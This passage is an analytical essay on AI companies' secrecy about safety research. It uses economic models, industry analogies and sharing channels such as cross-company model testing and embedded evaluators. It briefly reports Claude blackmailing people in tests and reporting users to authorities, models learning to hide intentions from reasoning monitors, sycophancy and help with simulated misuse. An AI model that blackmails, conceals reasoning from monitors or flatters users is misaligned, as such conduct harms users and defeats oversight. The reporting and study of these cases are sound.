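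Fear of bad publicity is sometimes reasonable. Early results can cause a false alarm, and the author accepts that a company might briefly keep them internal while it checks them. Readers of the post disagreed about Anthropic's reports that Claude had blackmailed people in tests and tried to contact the authorities about users' wrongdoing. One complained that the press had punished Anthropic for being open. Another thought Anthropic had presented the behaviour as a feature and deserved the criticism.

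The author thinks that two more ordinary explanations probably account for most unpublished safety work. Researchers are short of time, and companies give priority to putting a method into their own products. Much of the work also consists of small engineering improvements that do not seem worth a paper. These can add up. If a team makes 12 improvements in a year and each cuts the rate at which an agent cheats by 5 per cent, the rate falls to

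0.95¹² ≈ 0.54

of what it was. An agent that cheated on 50 tasks in 1,000 now cheats on 27. If each improvement took a month to write up, publishing them all would use a full year of one researcher's time. Company B would lose the benefit of a year's progress without anyone at A having decided to keep a secret.

The author also accepts the two safety reasons for secrecy already discussed, that publication can help attackers and can make rivals' models more capable. A less familiar concern is that developers train models on internet text, including safety papers, and that training on descriptions of AI misbehavior may make a model more likely to misbehave. The researcher Alex Turner calls this possibility "self-fulfilling misalignment". Turner does not think people should stop sharing their views because of it, and a developer can remove such papers from its own training data.

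### What employees say

*On closed-door AI safety research* also collects accounts from current and former employees. Those from OpenAI seem to conflict. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that many people there worked on safety but that the company did not publish most of their work. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said that the company publishes most of its research relevant to existential risk (threats to humanity's survival).

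French-Owen and Gao could both be right. French-Owen was describing safety work mainly on practical dangers, such as hate speech, self-harm, biological weapons and hidden instructions that hijack a model. Much of this work probably goes into filters and monitors. Gao was talking about a narrower field, in which researchers have more to gain from publishing. If so, OpenAI tends not to publish the safeguards it runs every day, which fits the shortage of papers on filtering.

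Experiences differed even within the narrower field. Steven Adler, a former employee, said he met resistance on several projects when he tried to publish research that drew attention to existential risk. Gao warned that his own freedom might not be typical. A former policy researcher said approval to publish had become harder to get over the years, especially for papers that described a problem without a solution. That sounds more like fear of embarrassment than protection of a trade secret. Another former employee said that OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company has since disbanded, was mostly free to publish.

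The accounts from Anthropic are more consistent. In late 2023 a prominent member of its technical staff told the post's author that the company's policy was to publish safety research even at a commercial cost, though it did not publish everything. A lead researcher said much the same in 2025 and described colleagues as "generally very free to publish things". Teams weighed how useful a paper would be against the effort of writing it.

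Both Anthropic sources were anonymous, and employees may have reasons to present their company favourably. Their accounts also predate the company's preparations to sell shares to the public. The author acknowledges that he or she had limited time and contacts, so these conversations are better evidence of the range of reasons for withholding work than of how common each reason is. They also suggest that a researcher who expects a difficult review may never write the paper, which would make secrecy harder to measure.

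### Valuable methods that companies published

Companies do publish some methods that customers would pay for. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) is about getting good behaviour to carry over to situations unlike those in training. After the researchers trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell almost to zero. Training on cases similar to the test also improved the test scores, but not the results of separate audits.

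A competitor could use both findings. Without the second, B might spend months training on cases like its own tests, see its scores rise, and sell an agent that still misbehaves elsewhere. Businesses want agents that stay reliable in unfamiliar situations, so Anthropic probably gave up some commercial advantage by publishing. It is hard to say how much, because its newest models may depend on data and refinements that the research does not describe.

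Anthropic had also published constitutional AI, and it later published its cheaper filter for weapons content. If the company hid every profitable safety method, it would have kept all three secret.

OpenAI has publicly warned other developers against penalising bad intentions in a model's written reasoning, because the model may learn to hide them from monitors. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI later found it had accidentally done this, to a limited extent, while training some released models. OpenAI disclosed the error, corrected the training and found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become harder to monitor. The disclosure shows that fear of bad publicity does not entirely determine what OpenAI shares. It also gave competitors a reason to check their own training for the same error.

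The closest example from Google DeepMind is a paper of more than 100 pages on its approach to the safety of artificial general intelligence, published in the same month as the Financial Times report. So the new rules did not stop DeepMind from publishing safety work. But a competitor can do less with a broad research plan than with a tested training method, so the paper is weaker evidence that DeepMind gives away commercially valuable methods.

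A company may publish a valuable method because it expects the recruits and reputation it gains to be worth more than the lead it gives up. Publication therefore does not prove that the company expected to lose money.

### How long a secret lasts when people change jobs

A method that a company never publishes can still reach competitors when its researchers change jobs. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from the British firm Zeki Data on research and advanced-engineering staff at ten companies. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. Zeki Data also found that 13 of the 29 people who wrote the paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, had left the company.

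These figures allow a rough estimate of how long knowledge stays inside one company. The AlphaFold2 paper came out about five years earlier, so its authors left at a rate of about 11 per cent a year. If the same rate applied to people who know a safety method, and 60 per cent of leavers went to the three rivals, about 7 per cent would move to one of them each year. The chance that at least one of n people does so within a year is then

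1 − 0.93ⁿ.

The chance that a secret leaks is about 20 per cent if three people know it, 52 per cent if ten do, and 97 per cent if 50 do. A method that a team of ten uses would therefore have about an even chance of staying secret for the 12 months that A's lead lasts in the earlier example.

The AlphaFold2 researchers are unusually famous and did not work on AI safety, so their departure rate may be higher than an ordinary safety team's. The formula also assumes that people leave independently, but they often leave in groups, which makes it more likely both that nobody leaves in a given year and that several people leave at once.

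Trade-secret law still applies to what researchers remember when they change jobs, and most presumably try to respect it. But what they know affects their work even if they reveal nothing. Someone who watched three approaches fail at one company is unlikely to suggest them at the next. Ideas also travel between people who never change employer. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes a former OpenAI employee who said that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally", and suggests that this may help companies based near one another.

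How much a departing employee can pass on depends on the method. A's fix for cheating agents might be to lock the test files during training, which takes one sentence to explain. A good filter may depend on tens of thousands of labelled examples, which nobody can memorise. A secret that is easy to explain probably lasts only months once many people know it, while a large private dataset can stay secret for as long as the company protects it.

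Researchers who change companies also spread methods unevenly, because a weak company learns little this way if it cannot attract experienced people. The most common destination for people leaving DeepMind was Anthropic, which has the highest overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's index and so perhaps the least to learn about safety. Mistral, one of the companies with failing grades, has gained from DeepMind's declining share of hiring in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but DeepMind's own staff did not necessarily move there.

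Secrecy may encourage people to leave. In 2023 DeepMind was hiring about 12 researchers and engineers for each one it lost. By the third quarter of 2026 it was hiring only about two. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers suggest that the rules may have made DeepMind less appealing. One scientist quoted in the Financial Times called a ban on publishing "a career killer", and ITdaily reports that some people left directly because of the restrictions.

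But the five current and former DeepMind employees who spoke to Nolan blamed the departures on higher pay elsewhere, low morale, frustration over Google's position in the AI race and the attraction of shares in companies that were about to go public. Anthropic offered both such shares and a reputation for letting researchers publish, so its success in recruiting from DeepMind doesn't show how much each mattered. Publication limits probably led some researchers to leave DeepMind, but nobody has estimated how many. Those who joined competitors took with them some of the knowledge that the limits were supposed to protect.

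### What outsiders cannot know

Former employees are among the best sources on unpublished work, but some may not feel free to talk. International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) describes a Washington Post investigation, which found that some of DeepMind's London staff have contracts forbidding them to criticise Google even after they leave. Google says it does not enforce the clause against former employees and has changed the terms for new employees. Current employees want the clause removed from existing contracts too, because an executive's assurance leaves them uncertain. The clause covers criticism, not only secrets, so it could discourage someone from saying that Google had blocked a safety paper even if they revealed nothing about the method.

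Official safety reports also have gaps. Meta's safety framework allows it to remove trade secrets from the reports it publishes on new models, and xAI's allows similar cuts to protect intellectual property. Readers can see that something is missing but often cannot judge whether it matters. Anthropic's scaling policy partly addresses this. If the company publishes a heavily redacted risk report on a highly capable model, an external reviewer must see a nearly complete version and assess whether the cuts were justified. However, the reviewer examines only the risk report, not all of the company's unpublished methods.

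When a company has published nothing on a safety topic, outsiders usually cannot tell whether it has done the research. Delaney and colleagues found no papers from the companies on controlling misaligned models. The companies might not have tried, might have tried and failed, might have had a working method that nobody had time to write up, or might have had one that a manager had decided to keep secret. Only the last is safety hoarding, but all four would result in no published papers.

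A company could partly show how much safety work it withholds, and why, without revealing any methods. Each year it could publish how many safety papers its researchers submitted for internal review, how many it delayed or refused, and whether the reason was security, competition or quality. Refusing 40 papers out of 100, mostly on competitive grounds, would give much more reason to suspect hoarding than refusing 5 that all described ways to defeat a filter. These figures would still leave out papers that researchers never submitted because they expected a refusal.

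## Does secrecy increase or reduce investment in safety?

Defenders of secrecy argue that a company will spend more on safety research if it alone can profit from the results. Opponents reply that secrecy makes several companies pay for the same discovery. Both can be right, because companies can spend more on research without getting more safety from it. Economists have modelled this problem since the 1980s, and carmakers and nuclear plant owners have faced it in practice.

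### Two companies that learn from each other

A much-used model comes from d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*. Two companies sell the same product. Each decides how much research to do, and then how much to sell. Research lowers the cost of supplying each unit, and part of the benefit spills over to the competitor. If company A does an amount of research xA, company B does xB, and the spillover is b, then

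A's cost reduction = xA + b × xB.

When b is 0, both companies keep everything secret, and when b is 1, each learns everything the other discovers. A cheaper filter fits the model well because it lowers the cost of answering each request. A fix that makes customers willing to pay a dollar more would raise profit as much as one that cuts costs by a dollar.

Take a case in which the keenest customer would pay 10 dollars more for a unit than it costs to supply before any research. Each extra unit sold lowers the price by 1 dollar, and an amount of research x costs 2x² dollars, so each further improvement is more expensive than the last. If each company chooses the research that maximises its own profit, both settle on

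x = 10(2 − b) / [18 − (2 − b)(1 + b)].

The term 2 − b shrinks as the spillover grows, because A's research then also lowers the costs of its competitor. If the companies instead choose their research together to maximise their joint profit, but still compete for customers, both settle on

x = 10(1 + b) / [18 − (1 + b)²].

The two formulas give these results:

| Spillover | Research by each company, deciding separately | Cost reduction for each | Research by each company, deciding jointly | Cost reduction for each |
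|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Half | 0.95 | 1.43 | 0.95 | 1.43 |
| Full | 0.63 | 1.25 | 1.43 | 2.86 |

When the companies decide separately, moving from full secrecy to full sharing halves the research that each one does. But each also receives the other's research, so research lowers its costs by 1.25 dollars in both cases. Its research spending drops by three quarters, from 3.13 dollars to 0.78. Secrecy increases investment here, but the companies could get the same cost reduction for less money by sharing.

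This tie does not depend on the figures. When the companies decide separately, the spillover affects the total cost reduction only through (2 − b)(1 + b), where b is the share of the benefit that spills over. This expression equals 2 under both full secrecy (b = 0) and full sharing (b = 1), and peaks at 2.25 when b is one half. By the same algebra, full secrecy and full sharing tie for any number of equal companies.

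Publishing safety methods therefore does not necessarily increase anyone's effort. In this example, effort rises only if the companies share everything and also set their research budgets together, which more than doubles the cost reduction, to 2.86 dollars. Setting budgets together while keeping the results secret gives the worst outcome in the table. Under secrecy, much of what A earns from its research is business taken from B, and companies that care about their joint profit stop funding research to take business from each other.

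D'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) corrected a reversed inequality in the original article with an erratum. Companies do the most research when they decide everything separately if the spillover is 0.4 or less. The erratum also suggests that general research leaks to competitors more than applied development does. If so, an idea such as training on human feedback would have a large spillover regardless of what its inventor wanted, while the work of tuning one company's filter would have a small one.

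### Why neither company wants to share first

D'Aspremont and Jacquemin treat the spillover as fixed, but an AI company partly chooses how much of its research spills over to competitors. Suppose that A and B have each done 1.25 units of research, and each now decides whether to let the other use the results. Under D'Aspremont and Jacquemin's profit formula, each company makes a profit of 10.9 dollars if neither shares and 14.2 dollars if both do. If only A shares, A makes 8.0 dollars and B makes 17.9.

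Companies A and B each do better by keeping their safety methods secret, whether or not the other shares. Both therefore keep them secret, although both would earn more if both shared. This gives them a commercial reason to exchange methods under a contract that requires each to share its results in return for the other's, but neither has a commercial reason to publish alone.

Cooperation can also harm customers, even when it helps research. If the companies share everything and agree on how much to sell as well as how much research to do, their cost reduction rises further, from 2.86 dollars to 3.33, but they sell 22 per cent less, at a higher price. This is one reason antitrust authorities pay attention to arrangements between competitors.

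The formulas leave out harm to outsiders, which is their most important omission for AI. A filter that only stops a stranger from making a weapon lowers neither company's costs and brings in no customers, so under the formulas the companies would do no research on it, with or without secrecy. Even without counting outsiders, the companies do too little research. With full sharing, a planner who set both research and sales and weighed customers' benefits equally with profits would choose a cost reduction of 10 dollars, more than three times what the companies choose together.

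The model also assumes that A's discoveries are always new to B. If both companies spend a year finding the same fix for cheating agents, neither learns anything from sharing it. Sharing would then save money only if they divided the work beforehand, or if the first to succeed told the other at once. The two companies in the model are also identical, which excludes the case where sharing may protect the public most, when a careful company helps a careless one.

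### When sharing attracts customers

In the first model, A loses by helping B because customers who go to B do not go to A. The result can be different if sharing makes customers trust the whole industry more. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, studied companies that invest in computer security and can tell one another about attacks, weaknesses and remedies. The American government had encouraged industries to set up centres for exchanging this information.

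Two companies sell similar but not identical products. Each chooses how much to invest in security and what fraction of its security information to share, and then sets its price. If t stands for investment and s for the fraction shared, then

change in demand for A = tA − k × tB + d × tB × sB − leakage cost.

B's investment hurts A because some customers move to the better-protected company, and k measures this loss. But the information B shares helps A, because customers then expect A's own defences to work better, and d measures this gain. The leakage cost is the business A loses when information it shared about its own weaknesses gets out. If k is 0.2, d is 0.5 and leakage is ignored, B's investment helps A on balance when B shares more than 40 per cent of what it knows.

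B has a reason to help A because A raises its price when demand for its product grows, which lets B raise its price too. Gal-Or and Ghose find that when one company shares or invests more, the other responds by doing more of both. The effect is stronger when the two products are close substitutes, because the companies then gain more from weaker price competition. A company that commits first also shares and invests more than it would if both committed at the same time, which is a little like the race to the top.

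But neither company shares everything in Gal-Or and Ghose's model, which assumes that the harm from leaks eventually outweighs the benefit of sharing. In January 2003 a security firm, NGSS, broke off relations with CERT, a government-sponsored centre for reporting weaknesses, after claiming that CERT had passed its information to potential competitors. In the model, companies that set their sharing and investment together do more of both than companies that decide separately, though still less than would be best for society.

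The two models differ mainly in what a competitor does with the knowledge. Gal-Or and Ghose show this by adding a security cost that grows with sales to their own model. If shared information lowers that cost for B, B can cut its prices, and A has less reason to share. Sharing a cheaper filter would have this effect, since B would save money on every request. A joint system for reporting incidents is closer to their main case, because it might reassure customers without lowering B's costs much.

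For AI, the optimistic version requires customers to notice that the companies are sharing and to trust them more for it. This seems plausible for a bank's security department but much less so for most chatbot users. If customers do not respond, or if they worry about incidents they would otherwise not have heard of, the companies in this model share nothing.

### Competition over speed

Neither model includes the pressure to be first. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) analyse companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. A company that puts more into safety makes a catastrophe less likely but moves more slowly, so a competitor is more likely to reach AGI first. In their analysis, if the same total resources are divided among more companies, the companies put a larger share into speed, and the risk of catastrophe when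 AGI arrives goes up.

There is also a critical number of companies below which a company expects to benefit from achieving AGI. When there are more companies than that, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a company would suffer from a competitor's catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win.

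The number of companies also determines what happens when all of them get more resources. AGI always arrives sooner, but the risk of catastrophe falls if there are few companies and rises if there are many. A shared safety method is a bit like extra resources, since a company that receives it can reach the same level of safety for less money and spend the rest as it likes. If the comparison holds, sharing would reduce the risk in an industry of two or three leading companies and could increase it in a crowded one. But the comparison is loose, because a safety method, unlike extra money, also changes how useful further spending on safety is.

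They also find that a company that credibly commits to moving cautiously and investing more in safety gets its competitors to slow down as well, and all of them can end up better off. Secrecy matters more directly here, because competitors cannot respond to a safety budget they know nothing about. The company could solve this by letting an auditor confirm how much it spends on safety and how long it tests each model, without revealing its safety methods.

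All three models rest on assumptions that nobody has tested on AI developers. The closest evidence comes from industries where competitors had similar reasons to keep safety knowledge secret or share it.

### Self-driving cars

A company that develops self-driving cars learns a great deal from crashes and near misses, and other companies could learn from them too. In *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked why companies seldom share this information beyond what the law requires. During 2023 they interviewed twelve people who worked with such data, each at a different organisation, for 50 to 90 minutes. Half worked in the traditional car industry and half in specialised self-driving technology. Two of the researchers coded the transcripts and grouped the responses into themes.

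The interviewees all accepted that sharing data would have benefits. Most did not think privacy was a serious obstacle, because their companies already blurred faces. Their main objection was that the data would reveal how a company worked. The choice of events to record shows what its engineers consider dangerous, the labels show how they train their models, and the data also show where the cars fail. One interviewee called data "the new gold", because the first company to develop a solution is the first to reach the market.

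Some of what they described supports the argument that exclusive knowledge encourages investment. One company stopped paying outsiders to label its recordings and built its own department of 600 to 700 people to do the work. Companies also developed their own tools for finding rare events in large numbers of recordings. These companies might have spent less if competitors could have used the results.

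But another interviewee described wasted effort in the San Francisco Bay Area, where he said many companies' cars "just collect the same data over and over". None of the interviewees reported using outside crash data to design their vehicles. Many believed their employer was ahead in some part of the work but admitted that no company was ahead in everything. This is roughly a situation where two companies would both gain from an exchange but neither wants to share first.

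The interviews are good evidence of how people in the industry think about safety data, but they cannot show whether secrecy raised total investment, because there was no comparison group of similar companies that shared their data. Sandhaus and colleagues recruited through their own professional networks because companies' concern for their intellectual property made open recruitment difficult. They warn that this may have favoured people more willing to talk. The interviews also reflect a Western point of view.

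AI companies' incident data reveals much the same things as crash data. A record of how users got past a model's refusals shows where its training is weak, and an engineer at a competitor might work out from it how the company tried to fix the weakness. But AI companies may have less incentive than self-driving car companies to keep this data secret. As *On closed-door AI safety research* points out, buyers already demand safety from a self-driving car, and a company cannot put its cars on the road until it has shown they are safe. Better crash data can therefore determine when the company starts earning money. An AI developer can often sell a model without solving the safety problems its researchers are working on.

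The case for secrecy is also stronger in AI because details of a safety failure can be easier to misuse. Few people could use a recording of a near miss to cause a crash, but anybody can take a prompt that gets past one model's refusals and immediately try it on another.

Carmakers have sometimes given safety technology away. Sandhaus and colleagues mention that Volvo let other manufacturers use its patent on the modern seat belt for free, which reportedly saved millions of lives. Volvo could have charged for the patent, but it could hardly have kept the seat belt as a trade secret, because a seat belt is much easier to copy from a finished car than a training method is from a finished model.

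### Pollution controls

In 1955 American carmakers agreed to license their patents on pollution controls to one another, an arrangement that resembles the sharing people now recommend for AI safety. In January 1969 the Department of Justice sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. According to The Pop History Dig, the department accused them of conspiring for sixteen years to prevent and delay the use of devices that reduce exhaust pollution.

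According to the court's opinion on vLex, the government alleged that the companies had eliminated competition in researching, developing, making and installing the devices, and in buying patents from outsiders. Time reported a further claim that the carmakers eventually acted only because companies outside the industry had developed similar devices. The carmakers denied any wrongdoing, and Chrysler said the charges would inhibit joint work on pollution.

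They settled that October without a trial. The settlement forbade them to share confidential information about pollution controls or to present a joint position to regulators, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). So for more than a decade, a court order prevented competitors from sharing some of the knowledge that would have made their products less harmful.

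The order later became more permissive. The *Modified Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1982) still banned agreements to delay the devices but allowed otherwise lawful joint research. Companies that agreed to license future patents to one another, or to restrict publicity about their research, had to send a copy of the agreement to the Department of Justice. They also had to license their older patents from the 1955 arrangement to anyone who asked, without charging royalties of their own.

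The research model partly explains the accusation. If every discovery goes to every competitor, no company can win customers by making one, so each does less research. But in the model, companies do more research if they share everything and decide together, and the government alleged the opposite. The difference is in who benefits. Car buyers paid up to 50 dollars for each device, according to Time, while most of the cleaner air went to other people. When customers do not want a measure, companies that decide on it together have a reason to agree on less of it.

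This is a serious warning for safeguards against the misuse of AI. If five developers met to exchange filters and discovered that they all lose customers when a filter refuses too much, they could improve the filters or quietly agree on weaker ones. If they then all told a regulator that nothing stricter was feasible, the regulator would have no competitor's account to compare with theirs.

The case is much weaker evidence that sharing patents by itself suppresses innovation. The government alleged that the companies had agreed both to share patents and to delay, and a company can share without delaying. The settlement contained no finding or admission, so it did not establish that either agreement had slowed progress. In a later private lawsuit, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the plaintiffs conceded that proof of any specific delay was not at issue.

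Exhaust is also easier to regulate than AI. An official can measure what comes out of a car without understanding the device that cleans it, and can set a limit that every manufacturer must meet. No test measures an AI model's safety as reliably, so regulators depend more on what developers tell them. Sharing is therefore more valuable if developers are honest, but dishonest developers can also do more harm by colluding.

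### Nuclear power

American nuclear companies set up INPO after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and it sends teams to evaluate each plant. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, found that each plant was evaluated about once every 17 months. INPO's standards were broader and more demanding than the minimum set by the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO had no legal power over the plants and relied on pressure from other companies and on shared experience.

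INPO also collected reports of faults and warned every plant that might have the same problem. In February 1990, for example, it warned plants about a type of pressure valve that had opened too early or released too much. A plant that had never had trouble with this valve could check its own before anything went wrong.

These arrangements address two problems that publication does not. They make free-riding harder, because if a plant owner fails to act on a competitor's report, inspectors will raise it at the next inspection. They also let a plant describe an embarrassing mistake without press coverage, because INPO keeps its reports confidential.

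The companies accepted this partly because a failure at one could hurt them all, as NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* acknowledges. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, adds a financial reason. He says INPO membership was voluntary only in theory, because under American nuclear liability law the owners in effect insured one another against accidents, and a plant outside INPO would have found it nearly impossible to get insurance.

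Confidentiality left the public less informed. The NRC issued about 90 public notices of possible safety problems each year. Over two years it did not issue about 12 others, or about one in 16 of the notices it would otherwise have issued, because INPO had already warned the industry, as it had about the faulty valve. Plant owners still had to file public reports of individual events, but people outside the industry did not learn that the regulator thought other plants might have the same fault. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices whether or not INPO had issued a warning.

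INPO was still operating more than 45 years after the Three Mile Island accident, when it helped write the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). This is evidence that companies can share safety information for decades. It is weaker evidence that sharing made them invest more in safety, because the plants also faced stricter regulation after the accident, and GAO did not try to separate the two effects.

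Like the plant owners, AI developers have similar technology with similar weaknesses, and they may share a reputation. They differ most in how they compete. In 1979 most American electricity companies were regulated local monopolies, so an engineer in Pennsylvania could explain a repair to one in California without losing customers. Regulators also generally let the companies recover approved costs through electricity prices. By contrast, A may lose 10 million dollars a month if it explains its fix for cheating agents to B.

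AI developers also lack the insurance arrangement that Devanney describes. If an insurer charged one developer more after an accident at another, the first would have a financial reason to find out how the second tests its models and to help improve them. The insurer would also need to be able to refuse cover to a developer that rejected inspection, and a developer rich enough to do without insurance could ignore the insurer.

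## How competitors can share without publishing

Company A can show a safety method to company B under a confidentiality contract, so that neither attackers nor the public see it. This answers the objection that publishing a filter's rules would help people planning an attack. It does not help A with its fix for cheating agents, because A loses $10 million a month once B has the fix, whether B learned it from a paper or in a private meeting. So A would want something of similar value in return, such as a fee or one of B's own methods.

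Most private channels that AI companies have set up avoid this problem because companies use them to share warnings, test results or evidence of risk, and rarely safety methods.

### Warnings through the Frontier Model Forum

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its member companies had signed an agreement to share information. The members that year were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

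- vulnerabilities, such as a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards
- threats, such as evidence that a group is trying to misuse a model
- capabilities of concern, meaning signs that a model can do something dangerous.

All three announced categories describe problems and do not include training methods or filters, though a member that reports a vulnerability may also explain how it repaired its own model. Sharing is voluntary, and in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) found very few public details about how it works. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many warnings the members have exchanged or whether anyone acted on them. One known use, against Chinese distillation, protects the members' business as well as the public.

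Warning a competitor about a weakness can be valuable even without sharing a fix. Suppose company A discovers that requests in a rare language get past its filter. If A sends company B a few examples, B can try them on its own filter the same day and start working on a fix if they get through. A gives up little, and B does not learn how A's filter works. But B must find its own fix, which may be slow if its engineers are less experienced.

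The forum also reaches only its members, which in 2025 did not include xAI, Mistral or any Chinese developer. Some of the companies with the weakest safety records therefore had no right to its warnings.

### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results in August. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its models so the testers could see how the models themselves behaved.

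Anthropic tested four OpenAI models and found that o3, a model trained to reason before answering, behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with simulated misuse, including requests about drugs and biological weapons. Every model from both companies except o3 had some tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. On questions designed to provoke invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. The Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override those instructions, but OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were better at resisting some tricks for getting past refusals.

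Neither company had to explain how it trained its models. The benefit came from using tests that the models' own developer had not written. If A's tests catch 80 per cent of a model's faults, and B's tests independently catch 80 per cent, together they catch

1 − 0.2² = 0.96,

or 96 per cent. If both companies look for the same faults, the second set of tests adds nothing.

The exercise also avoided the awkwardness that reportedly led Google DeepMind to hold back research on OpenAI's weaknesses, because each company had agreed to the other's tests. But Felstead points out that it covered only models already available to the public. Any fault the testers found had already reached users, and either company could have run many of the same tests from an ordinary account. Testing unreleased models would be more useful but require more trust, since each company would see what the other was about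 to sell. Neither company appears to have published a second round.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
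2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Amodei warns that some of this would be "legally challenging" without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors. None of the steps requires a company to give a rival its safety methods. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei still expects those methods to spread because companies publish them, and he proposes making embedded evaluators part of a future law.

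Karpf reports that two rivals, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, responded favourably to the first essay. Later that month, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had begun working inside the company. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. It says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the METR staff company equipment and workspace, but can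 require them to remove some sensitive findings from what they publish.

METR used this access to study how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. Over eleven weeks METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it.

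METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so the public cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic said the removed information was confidential and could speed up other developers. METR was free to reveal that there had been redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

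Anthropic's explanation does not show whether safety or commerce was the main reason, because facts that would help rivals build more capable models usually have commercial value too. METR can judge this better than the public because it saw the originals. In an earlier review, METR (2025) found that Anthropic's redactions to a risk report were justified on balance.

METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on a private version of an August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This disagreement is some evidence that access has not made the evaluators merely repeat the company's view.

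A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic why there were redactions in the study of its research. In a letter of 4 December, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland called the missing information "highly commercially sensitive" and said the company could not give it to the committee (White, 2026). She accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and described this as a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

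Embedded evaluators thus tell competitors at most a company's results. This can still support a race to the top, because an evaluator can confirm claims that customers cannot check, such as how often a monitor inside A catches a dangerous action. An evaluator who works at both companies may notice that A has solved a problem B still has, but confidentiality would normally prevent the evaluator from telling B how A solved it.

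### OpenAI's training losses

On 22 November OpenAI published a set of numbers that developers usually keep to themselves. They measure how well its models predict text at the end of pretraining, the long first stage of training, before the company teaches them to follow instructions. The text is a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, its loss is

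loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n.

A model that gives each correct token a probability of one quarter has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. If that probability rises to one half, the loss falls to about 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which gives 4 and 2 here. The model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among that many equally likely tokens. OpenAI measured this loss on text that it had kept out of training, because a model can memorise text it has already seen, though people often call the figure a training loss.

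*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and since February it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as in the formula above, perplexity was falling by about 2 per cent a year and is now falling by about 14 per cent.

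Competitors would value this information because it shows how fast OpenAI's underlying models are improving. B can infer from a sharp drop in the loss that a better way of training exists and is worth spending money to look for. B can also learn from the figures where not to look. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. That information would have been useful to a competitor deciding in 2024 how to divide its computing power.

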